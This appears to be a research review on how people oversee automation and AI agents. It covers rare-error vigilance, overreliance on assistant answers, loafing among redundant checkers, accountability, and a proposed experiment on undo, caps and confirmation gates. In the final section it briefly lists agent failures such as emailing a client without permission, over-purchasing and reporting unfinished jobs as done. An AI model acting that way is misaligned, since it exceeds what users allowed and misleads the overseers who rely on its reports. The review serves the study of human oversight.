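The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets by analyzing millions of searches in an airport screening game. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time,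 according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

An experiment that plants many errors will therefore overstate how vigilant users are. If Wolfe and colleagues' figures applied to an agent's log, users would miss 7% of errors when every second entry contained one, but more than four times that share when only one entry in a hundred did. Planting errors at the lower, more realistic rate is slow, though, because a thousand entries would contain only ten.

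In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had twenty young adults each search 1,400 displays for tools. Half of the participants had a key that reversed their previous answer, much like an undo button. The table shows the share of tools participants missed.

| Displays containing a tool | No correction key | With key, before corrections | With key, after corrections |
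|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who had a key to reverse their answers gave first answers about as accurate as those of people without it, so they did not become noticeably more careless. This is one of the few direct tests of whether being able to reverse an answer reduces vigilance, but with ten people per group it could have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had no agent to delegate to.

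The correction key helped because people often realized they had seen a tool just after pressing "absent," which had become a quick, automatic response. It can't help when people never notice their error. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones, even when they could correct their answers. The key is therefore most like an undo button for an office worker who approves a deletion and immediately regrets it.

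It is hard to keep people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms.

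Airports use a related method, in which software inserts images of fake threats into scans of real bags. CREST, a British center for security research, cautions in a guide that the fakes may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common. The type of target matters too, because in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more of whichever target was relatively rare, even when the total number of targets stayed the same. A company that plants misspelled file names in an agent's work may therefore train its staff to find misspelled file names but not to notice a missing contract.

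### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI aid is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates to review 44 résumés each for a software job that needed mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international mathematics test, so he could score every decision. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

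He randomly assigned the recruiters to have no AI or one of three AI aids, which were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. Recruiters knew how accurate their aid was. They judged four résumés alone and then practiced with the aid on eight, with feedback after each decision. The main analysis covers the other 32 résumés, which they judged without feedback, and includes only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The table adds each aid's estimated effect to the average for recruiters without one.

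| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per résumé | Correct decisions | Accuracy score, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 s | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 s | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 s | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 s | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% aid spent much longer on each résumé than those with the 85% aid, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with having no AI, the weaker aid increased the time spent, perhaps because people stopped to compare a doubtful recommendation with their own opinion, but the better aid did not clearly reduce it. How often recruiters clicked to reveal parts of a résumé did not differ significantly between groups. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a flawed aid makes people think longer than it is that a good one makes them less attentive.

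The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the worse aid made better assessments, but their share of correct decisions was only one percentage point higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was larger on the ten-point score, which also counts recruiters' confidence in each decision, and was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

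Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% aid would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed its recommendations. On that measure, they followed the AI too little. Collins also notes that one group read that the tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording could have affected behavior as much as the numbers did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time result.

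Dell'Acqua does not separately report how often recruiters overruled right and wrong recommendations. A rough calculation from the table suggests they overruled about half of the 85% aid's wrong recommendations and nearly all of the 75% aid's. The second figure is hard to believe because recruiters made the wrong decision 28% of the time on their own, so the published averages may not be exactly consistent with each other.

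No journal seems to have published the study. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a recent article from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, still cites it as a 2022 working paper. The article calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the results on how much time recruiters spent but not for those on their accuracy.

### When watching less is sensible

Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, objected to calling every missed failure complacency. Even an ideal supervisor with several tasks sometimes has to look away from each one, and can miss a failure that happens then. In his view, researchers should call people complacent only if they look less often than an ideal supervisor would.

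The same holds in the office-worker model. When the worker's agent becomes more reliable, she should check less and will catch a smaller share of its errors, but no more errors get past her than before.

To distinguish sensible checking from neglect, researchers need to record when and how often people check and compare this with the best schedule for the task, as in the earlier calculation for flight simulations. They can also change the stakes or the reliability partway through. Once people have had time to notice that failures have become more serious or more likely, those who are checking sensibly should check more often, while those who have stopped paying attention will not.

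Performance on the other tasks is also informative. MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 40 students completed two 40-minute sessions of the flight simulation. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency toward complacency did worse at both monitoring the automation and tracking by hand, so they had not simply moved their attention from one task to the other. Finally, researchers should record whether a person looked at a failure without recognizing it, as some of the Volvo drivers did with the obstacle, because looking more often would not have helped that person.

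### Fewer errors or cheaper errors

A more reliable agent makes fewer errors, while an undo button makes each error less costly. Both can lead a user to check equally little. The table shows the best amount of checking in the office-worker model, where an error costs $1,000 without undo.

| Jobs with an error | Loss restored by undo | Best checking time | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 jobs | Cost of each missed error |
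|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 6.4 min | 96% | 2 | $1,000 |
| 1% | None | 3.2 min | 80% | 2 | $1,000 |
| 0.2% | None | 0 | 0% | 2 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 80% | 3.2 min | 80% | 10 | $200 |
| 5% | 96% | 0 | 0% | 50 | $40 |

The expected loss is $2 per job in every row, but a worker with a good undo button misses up to 25 times as many errors as one with a reliable agent. Each missed error costs little only if somebody later notices and undoes it. If nobody does, fifty errors cost $1,000 each.

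Experiments on reliability therefore can't replace experiments on undo. Adding undo doesn't change how often the agent makes errors, so the user's tendency to miss rare targets should not get worse, and she still has plenty of chances to learn that the agent makes mistakes. But if software automatically detects and reverses most errors before she sees them, the agent looks reliable to her, and the remaining errors are rare and ones the software could not repair.

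## When do people accept wrong answers from language-model assistants?

In three studies, people accepted about two-thirds of an AI assistant's wrong answers when nothing prompted them to doubt it. Warnings and forced delays can lower that share, but they can also lead people to reject right answers. Links to evidence look more promising because they make checking quicker. All three measures are meant to help people notice errors, but unlike undo, they don't reduce the consequences of an error.

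### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an automated system's output when it is wrong, and researchers measure it by the share of wrong answers that people accept. They need to report it alongside the share of right answers that people accept, just as they pair detection rates with false-alarm rates.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The table shows what a warning on every answer might do.

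| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User's correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 76 of 80 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 82 |
| Warning | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 |

The warning reduces overreliance by 20 percentage points but doesn't make the user more accurate, because out of every 100 answers she rejects four more wrong ones and four more right ones. This assistant is right 80% of the time, so a warning improves accuracy only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers by more than four times as many percentage points as it lowers acceptance of right ones. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the reduction for wrong answers would have to be more than 19 times as large.

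Accuracy counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally bad, though one may do more harm. If the office worker asks whether a file is safe to delete, accepting a wrong "yes" could destroy a contract, while rejecting a correct one leaves a spare file in the folder. The warning would then be worth having, though undo would make it less valuable by reducing the harm from a wrong deletion.

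### Making people think first

Before chat assistants became common, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, the use of interface designs that make people think for themselves instead of accepting suggestions out of habit. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested removing the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

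Three versions of the interface used cognitive forcing. One asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one showed the suggestion only on request, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. Two simpler versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference.

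With the simpler versions, people followed 64% of the wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove. Cognitive forcing lowered this to 48%. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, the drop from 30% to 26% could easily be chance. People with no AI still did best on the meals where the AI was wrong, picking the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 27% with cognitive forcing and 8% with the simpler versions.

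Cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People picked the right ingredient to remove in 57% of all meals with it and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, cognitive forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%, much as the warning did in the example.

People also tended to do worse in cases where the AI was wrong when they liked and trusted the system more, so a company that chose its design by user ratings might drop the design that protects users most. A confirmation gate interrupts people too, but it usually shows them the agent's decision before they have formed their own view.

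### Answers that express doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

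| | Same answer as the AI when it was right | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| General group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The comparison group in the first row, which had no AI, reached the same wrong answer about a third of the time, so the AI roughly doubled errors on those questions. It also made people less vigilant. The comparison group reported searching the web for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people whose AI never hedged.

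Overall accuracy was 63.9% with the AI that never hedged, 67.9% in the general group, and 72.8% in the first-person group. Only the first-person group did significantly better than the group whose AI never hedged. Hedging helped partly because the AI was wrong so often. If the general hedges had the same effects on an assistant that was right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would lower accuracy from about 89% to 80%. Hedges would be more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers.

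Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Kim and colleagues' participants accepted far more than 4% of hedged answers, perhaps because a full explanation with links followed each hedge.

### Evidence that users can check

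A hedge is a warning to be careful, but it doesn't help people find the error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. At first, they accepted 33 of 34 right answers and 9 of 13 wrong ones. They were about as confident when they accepted wrong answers (6.15 out of 7) as when they accepted right ones (5.97). The researchers then gave them follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, but participants changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases.

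Checking sources seemed to help more. When participants checked the sources for a wrong answer, they reached the correct answer seven times and kept the wrong one four times. But they chose when to check, so they may have checked mainly when they already had doubts. Sources also tended to make people more confident, which could be a problem if they never open the links. Kim and colleagues' participants said they used the linked sources for 64 to 72% of questions but clicked on a link for only 31 to 35%.

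*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that cites its evidence. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection cases with or without the assistant, which used the language model GPT-4.1. The assistant recommended whether the case passed each of seven legal requirements and linked to highlighted quotes and tables in the case files.

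On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster per requirement. The published rates imply that they found 75 of 89 defects (84%), compared with 67 (75%) for students without it. Students with the assistant wrongly rejected about 6% of the requirements that a case had met, compared with 11% for those without it. The assistant therefore helped students tell sound cases from faulty ones rather than only making them stricter. Six of the eight extra defects involved the same requirement, so the improvement in detection is less certain than the drop in wrongful rejections.

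The students accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The citations may explain why they did much better than people in the other studies. But the students also had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Court attorneys spend about four minutes per case on average and might open fewer of the quotes. No group in the experiment saw recommendations without citations, so it is unclear how much the citations helped.

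In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, spent about 15 minutes using a system that drafts literature reviews. The system requires users to approve the search strategy, the selected papers and the final report. Afterwards, 22 participants (34.9%) rated their trust in its output "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a 1 or 2.

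The researchers interpret a high rating as willingness to accept unchecked work, but it is at most a stated intention, because they did not plant errors or measure how carefully anyone checked. Everyone used the same gates, so the study can't show whether the gates made people more trusting. Kim and colleagues' participants reported using sources much more often than they clicked on them, so the share who would actually skip checking could be higher than 34.9%.

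### When beliefs carry over from one task to another

People often use the same assistant for several kinds of work, and their experience with one may affect how they treat the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this with 240 people and 7,200 trials. Each participant had ten trials each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, in an order that varied between participants. On every trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

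Participants also repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to be right. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, implies.

These beliefs predicted delegation. By a rough conversion, people whose estimates were 10 points higher had 17 to 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. Among people with the same belief about the AI, those more confident in their own ability delegated less.

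Biswas and colleagues consider any carryover between tasks irrational, which seems too strict because a system's success at one task can be evidence that it is good at another. The 3-point figure is also a correlation, and people who are generally optimistic about AI may give high estimates in every task, though the analysis partly adjusts for this. Because task order was random, a stronger test is whether the AI's actual accuracy in one task affected people's first estimate in the next. The paper gives conflicting accounts of that result. It reports no significant effect when accuracy replaces people's beliefs in the analysis, but then says accuracy predicted the next estimate when beliefs were left out.

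The experiment had no safety net, but similar carryover could occur when undo covers only some actions. Suppose undo recovers 90% of the loss from mistakes with files but nothing once an email is sent. If beliefs about undo carried over at the same rate as beliefs about accuracy, the office worker would think undo recovers 27% of the loss from a bad email. With the original numbers in the checking model, she would check each email job for 5.8 minutes instead of 6.4, and this false belief would cost her 11 cents per job. If she assumed undo worked as well for emails as for files, she would check for 1.8 minutes, and the false belief would cost her about $13 per job.

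The office worker might also take a long time to discover that she can't undo an email. Participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after every trial and still adjusted slowly, but she would find out only when she tried to undo one. Biswas and colleagues suggest that assistants display their reliability separately for each kind of task. Similarly, an assistant could label each action to show whether the user can reverse it.

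### Easier to notice or cheaper to make

None of these experiments varied how much a wrong answer harmed the user, for example by letting some participants reverse a decision after learning that it was wrong. Their results are a poor guide to the effects of an undo option, because making errors easier to find and making them less harmful can have opposite effects on how many errors people catch. The table compares these two changes in the office-worker model, assuming that links to evidence double the speed at which the worker finds errors.

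| | Best checking time | Errors caught | Residual loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log, no undo | 6.4 min | 96% | $2 | $8.44 |
| Log with links, no undo | 3.9 min | 98% | $1 | $4.91 |
| Ordinary log, undo restores 80% | 3.2 min | 80% | $2 | $5.22 |
| Log with links, undo restores 80% | 2.3 min | 90% | $1 | $3.30 |

Links and undo both save the worker time, but she catches more errors with links and fewer with undo. The law students, who were both faster and more accurate, fit the second row. If a company added both links and undo, the worker would catch fewer errors than with the ordinary log, even though each error would be easier to find. She would still be better off, as long as undo really restored 80% of the loss.

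## Do people check less carefully when someone or something else also checks?

People often check less when they share the job, mainly when they have other work to do or the other checker has a good record. Two checkers usually still catch more errors than one, but in some experiments they did not. A second check is a safety net because it can stop an error that the first person misses, so these experiments test something close to the effect of an undo option. Several of them also directly measure how much people check.

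### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose the office worker and a colleague both read the agent's log, and each catches 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, the colleague catches 80% of the errors the worker misses, so 4% get past them both. If each catches only 60% because the other is also checking, 16% get past, which is not much better than the 20% that one careful person would miss. If each catches less than about 55%, the pair misses more errors than that one person would.

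When one person misses an error, the other is often more likely to miss it too. For example, both are likely to overlook a deleted file. The table shows the share of errors that get past both people when their misses are independent, when they miss exactly the same errors, and halfway between.

| Each person catches | Independent misses | Halfway | Same misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
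| 60% | 16% | 28% | 40% |

Two people who relax and tend to overlook the same things can be less reliable than one careful person. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, groups of two or three are still more reliable than one person, but larger groups eventually become less reliable.

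It can also be sensible to check less carefully when someone else is checking. In the office-worker model, a colleague who will catch 80% of the errors the worker misses affects her choice in the same way as an undo button that restores 80% of the loss. She checks for 3.2 minutes instead of 6.4 and catches 80% of errors. Together they catch 96%, the same as she would alone in 6.4 minutes. If her colleague also spends 3.2 minutes, they have only divided the work between them. An employer who added the second check to improve accuracy would see no improvement, though neither of them was careless.

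### Loafing and compensation

Social loafing is psychologists' term for putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. For example, people pull a rope less hard and clap more quietly in a group. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) explains that loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a teammate performs well, and when teammates duplicate each other's work. All three are common when two people check the same log. The opposite effect is social compensation, where people work harder to make up for a weak partner.

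Loafing resembles free riding among insured people, and it can reduce attention as well as physical effort. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who did so alone.

### Two people watching the same automation

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, gives details of what appears to be the same experiment. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 flew a simulation alone and 96 flew in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions that the other instruments contradicted. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, but the pilot made all the responses and the co-pilot also did multiplication problems.

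On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between pairs and individuals. If each member of a pair had been as attentive as a person working alone, and the two had missed events independently, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 events. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would probably have detected such a large improvement. However, the researchers did not record how much each person monitored, so they could not tell whether people paid less attention when they had a partner or whether both members of a pair missed the same events.

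Cymek and her coauthors report that Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people checked an automated system less often, and were more likely to miss its failures, when they thought a partner was also monitoring it. But people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could have done little better, and the study did not compare pairs with individuals.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made that comparison with 36 participants, who supervised a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes while doing two other tasks. On each of 144 occasions, they could check the automation's diagnosis against the raw data. In the shared condition, which made up half the design, people heard that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

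People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average (78%), compared with 85 (59%) for those with a partner. In each pair, an average of 125 diagnoses (87%) were fully checked by at least one partner, whereas two independent people who each checked 78% would have covered 95%. The 13-diagnosis difference between pairs and people working alone was not statistically significant, but the experiment was small, and by a rough calculation the data are compatible with pairs checking anywhere from 6 fewer to 31 more. The pairs' advantage nearly disappeared after the first few minutes, as people working alone began to check more and those with partners less.

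The automation never failed in that experiment, so it could not show how many failures people would have caught. In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined results of a pair were no better than one person's.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

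In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot and had 42 students look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the software could record where they looked and for how long. Twenty participants saw marks that they believed came from a robot's inspection, while the other 22 worked alone. The marks were correct for the first 240 boards, but five of the 24 defects on the last 80 boards had no mark.

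The two groups spent about the same time searching (roughly 19 seconds per board at first and 11 by the end), uncovered about 90% of each picture, and rated their own effort similarly. But people working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five unmarked defects (66%), compared with 4.23 (85%) for people working alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suspect that participants kept moving the mouse but thought less about what they saw, much as some of the Volvo drivers looked at an obstacle without reacting.

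The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is weaker evidence. The rarity of unmarked defects, rather than social loafing, could also explain the difference. By the last 80 boards, people with the robot had seen 240 boards without an unmarked defect, while people working alone had been finding defects throughout. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add a group that works alone on boards with equally few defects.

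Even if people loafed, the robot helped a lot. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so participants who kept its correct marks and found an average of 3.3 of the other five would reach 98%. People working alone found about 80%.

### Checking before or after another person

Undo resembles a later check because it lets people correct errors they missed. If expecting a second chance makes people careless, they should also make less effort when they know a colleague will inspect their work next. Cymek tested this in two experiments, with final samples of 60 and 57 people. Participants searched noisy images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of them. Each participant worked alone, as the first of two inspectors, or as the second.

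In one experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. In the other, the second inspector saw marks from a fictional partner, who marked every target correctly in the first three-quarters of the images and no targets in the last quarter. The table shows the averages. The figures for pairs combine the work of first and second inspectors, whose computers were not actually connected.

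| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found, out of 9 per block | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks shown: targets found in last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks shown: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks shown: false alarms in whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

First inspectors did not relax in either experiment. When they knew that the next person would see their marks, they spent somewhat longer than people working alone, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. These results are a little reassuring about undo, but with groups of about 20, the experiments could have missed a moderate drop in effort. A colleague can also judge the first inspector's work, whereas a user who presses undo may be the only person who knows about the error.

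Second inspectors who saw the first inspectors' marks spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they may have become more reluctant to add marks themselves. When the marks were hidden, pairs found 71% of the targets, slightly more than the 64% expected if both people had worked independently and each had performed like someone working alone.

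Cymek summarizes two earlier experiments in which people checked chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less, but those who could not see them did not. The contrast fits the research on automation, in which monitoring declined most when people had other work. But the two sets of experiments differed in more than workload, so being busy may not have caused the loafing.

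People also seem to respond more to a partner's actual performance than to a description of it. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek reviews, the second person spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. In another study, some second inspectors heard that their partner was very experienced, although the partner had found only 66% of the defects. They did no worse than inspectors who had not heard this, presumably because they could see the partner's mistakes. In other experiments, people worked harder when their partner was weak.

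### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than a single check. Most of the studies comparing the two did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another review, notes that some checks are independent while others are "primed", meaning they are closer to confirming a colleague's answer. The two nurses' signatures do not show which kind of check took place.

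In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that they could have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not notice the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on the double check. The two simulations suggest different remedies, since reminding people to complete a check won't help if they look at the error and don't recognize it. Neither result shows whether the nurses would have been more careful if they had checked alone.

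### Holding people accountable

Expecting individual feedback removed the loafing in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. Participants who shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone and found a similar share of failures, so pairs now did better than individuals. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) also reports that accountability can increase accuracy and time spent on error checking. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated the difference.

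Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable in a flight simulation did not significantly change their performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help.

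One possible explanation is that people respond to the prospect of someone measuring their performance more than to a reminder of their responsibility. An employer could plant errors in an agent's log to measure how well people check it, and give them feedback.

Skitka's flight experiment also tested training and reminders. Participants who learned about automation bias followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

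### Hiding the first verdict or dividing the work

Hiding the first checker's verdict prevented loafing in the chemical experiments, where people were busy. Hiding it has a less clear benefit when inspection is the only task. In the last block of Cymek's letter searches, pairs found about 70% of the targets when marks were hidden and 67% when they were visible, though these figures come from separate experiments. Cymek also cites a mammography study in which hiding the first radiologist's reading slightly increased cancer detection but also increased false alarms.

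An employer could instead give each person sole responsibility for part of the work. Loafing theory supports this, since people loaf more when their contributions are redundant, but none of these experiments tested it directly. Dividing the work removes the second check. If two people each read half of a log and catch 80% of the errors in it, they miss 20% overall. If both read the whole log but check less carefully and each catch only 60%, they miss 16%, provided their misses are independent. Dividing the log takes much less time, so it may still be better when errors do little harm.

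### Losing the skill to check without help

A good automated checker could also leave people less able to check when it stops working. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) explores this with a theoretical model of an organization that decides how much practice and training to pay for. In the model, a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker works, so the organization maintains less of it.

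In the simulation, organizations with the best checker detect 99.3% of errors while it works, compared with 86.8% for those with the weakest. When the checker first fails, organizations that had the best one detect only 21.5% of errors, while those that had the weakest detect 75.0%. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points after ten periods of rebuilding skills. These numbers come from the model's assumptions rather than from observations of real staff. Relying on the better checker is still reasonable, because it lowers the organization's expected cost even after counting all the harm from missed errors.

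Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study as the closest evidence. After clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could explain some of the fall. Undo might also erode skill, because a user who seldom reads the log gets little practice at spotting wrong deletions. The model does not include this effect.

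## How should an experiment on safety nets for AI agents be designed?

The missing experiment would randomly give some people an undo option or a cap, then measure what they delegate to an agent and how well they check its work. It needs a second stage that tests everyone on the same jobs, because people with undo may delegate jobs in which errors are harder to find.

### A simulated office account

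In one workable design, each participant spends about an hour running a simulated office account with files, email and a purchasing budget. She starts with a $10 bonus and loses $6 of it if she misses a serious mistake by the agent. She can also earn 10 cents a minute by typing up receipts, so she gives up that pay while she reads the agent's log.

Software, rather than an experimenter who might convey expectations, randomly gives participants undo, a cap, both or neither. Any mistake that a participant misses comes to light at the end of the session, and undo then restores 80% of the loss. The cap limits the loss to $1.50 per job. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in one job in ten and each minute of checking finds 63% of the remaining errors. The checking model from the office-worker example then gives these predictions:

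| Safety net | Best checking time per job | Errors caught | Expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 min | 83% | 10 cents |
| Undo | 11 s | 17% | 10 cents |
| Cap | 24 s | 33% | 10 cents |
| Both | 0 | 0% | 3 cents |

The model predicts that undo will lower the detection rate by 67 percentage points without a cap but by only 33 points with one, because the cap leaves smaller losses for undo to reverse. An experiment that varied only undo would miss this difference. Real participants will probably respond much less than the model predicts, since people in the flood game who could lose twenty times as much spent only about 50% more on protection.

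The 63% is also an assumption. In a pilot study, researchers could close the log after 30 seconds, one minute or three minutes, chosen at random, and see how many errors people find in each case. Without those figures, they can't say how much checking would have been best.

Two more groups, with neither undo nor a cap, test confirmation gates. In one, the agent asks for approval before every action, and in the other it asks only before deletions, payments and outgoing messages. If each job has six actions, ten jobs produce 60 prompts in the first group and perhaps a dozen in the second. Both groups can also read the log, and an error counts as caught if the participant either refuses the action or flags it later. Including the log lets researchers check whether gates have the side effect of making people less likely to read it, since they have already approved each step.

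### Why the agent should follow a script

A scripted agent takes the same actions and makes the same errors for every participant. With a live model that made a mistake in 10% of jobs, about 35% of participants would see no mistakes in ten jobs and 26% would see more than one. This random variation would make the groups harder to compare, and the researchers would have to find the errors before they could score how well participants checked the agent's work.

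*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) generated a model's answers to questions about videos in advance, so that everyone in the same condition saw the same answers. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) showed all participants the same ten die rolls and used simple algorithms as agents in its first two studies.

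The errors should resemble those that agents make in real use. *Babysitting AI Agents* sorts users' complaints into five kinds, all of which can occur in an office account. The agent might put a file in the wrong folder despite clear instructions, keep buying after it has enough, email a client without permission, report an unfinished job as done, or send a rude reply. Participants in the study who had never experienced a kind of failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had. Researchers should therefore ask participants which kinds they have experienced before.

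A scripted agent can't respond to what the participant writes. Participants who can undo the agent's actions might write vaguer instructions and so cause more mistakes, but an experiment would detect this only if it used a live model. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives some reason to expect that instructions matter. In that study, 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. An agent that read the instructions matched 71% of a person's later choices, compared with 74% for an agent that saw 13 of that person's earlier choices. Showing the agent as few as two earlier choices could work as well as giving it the instructions.

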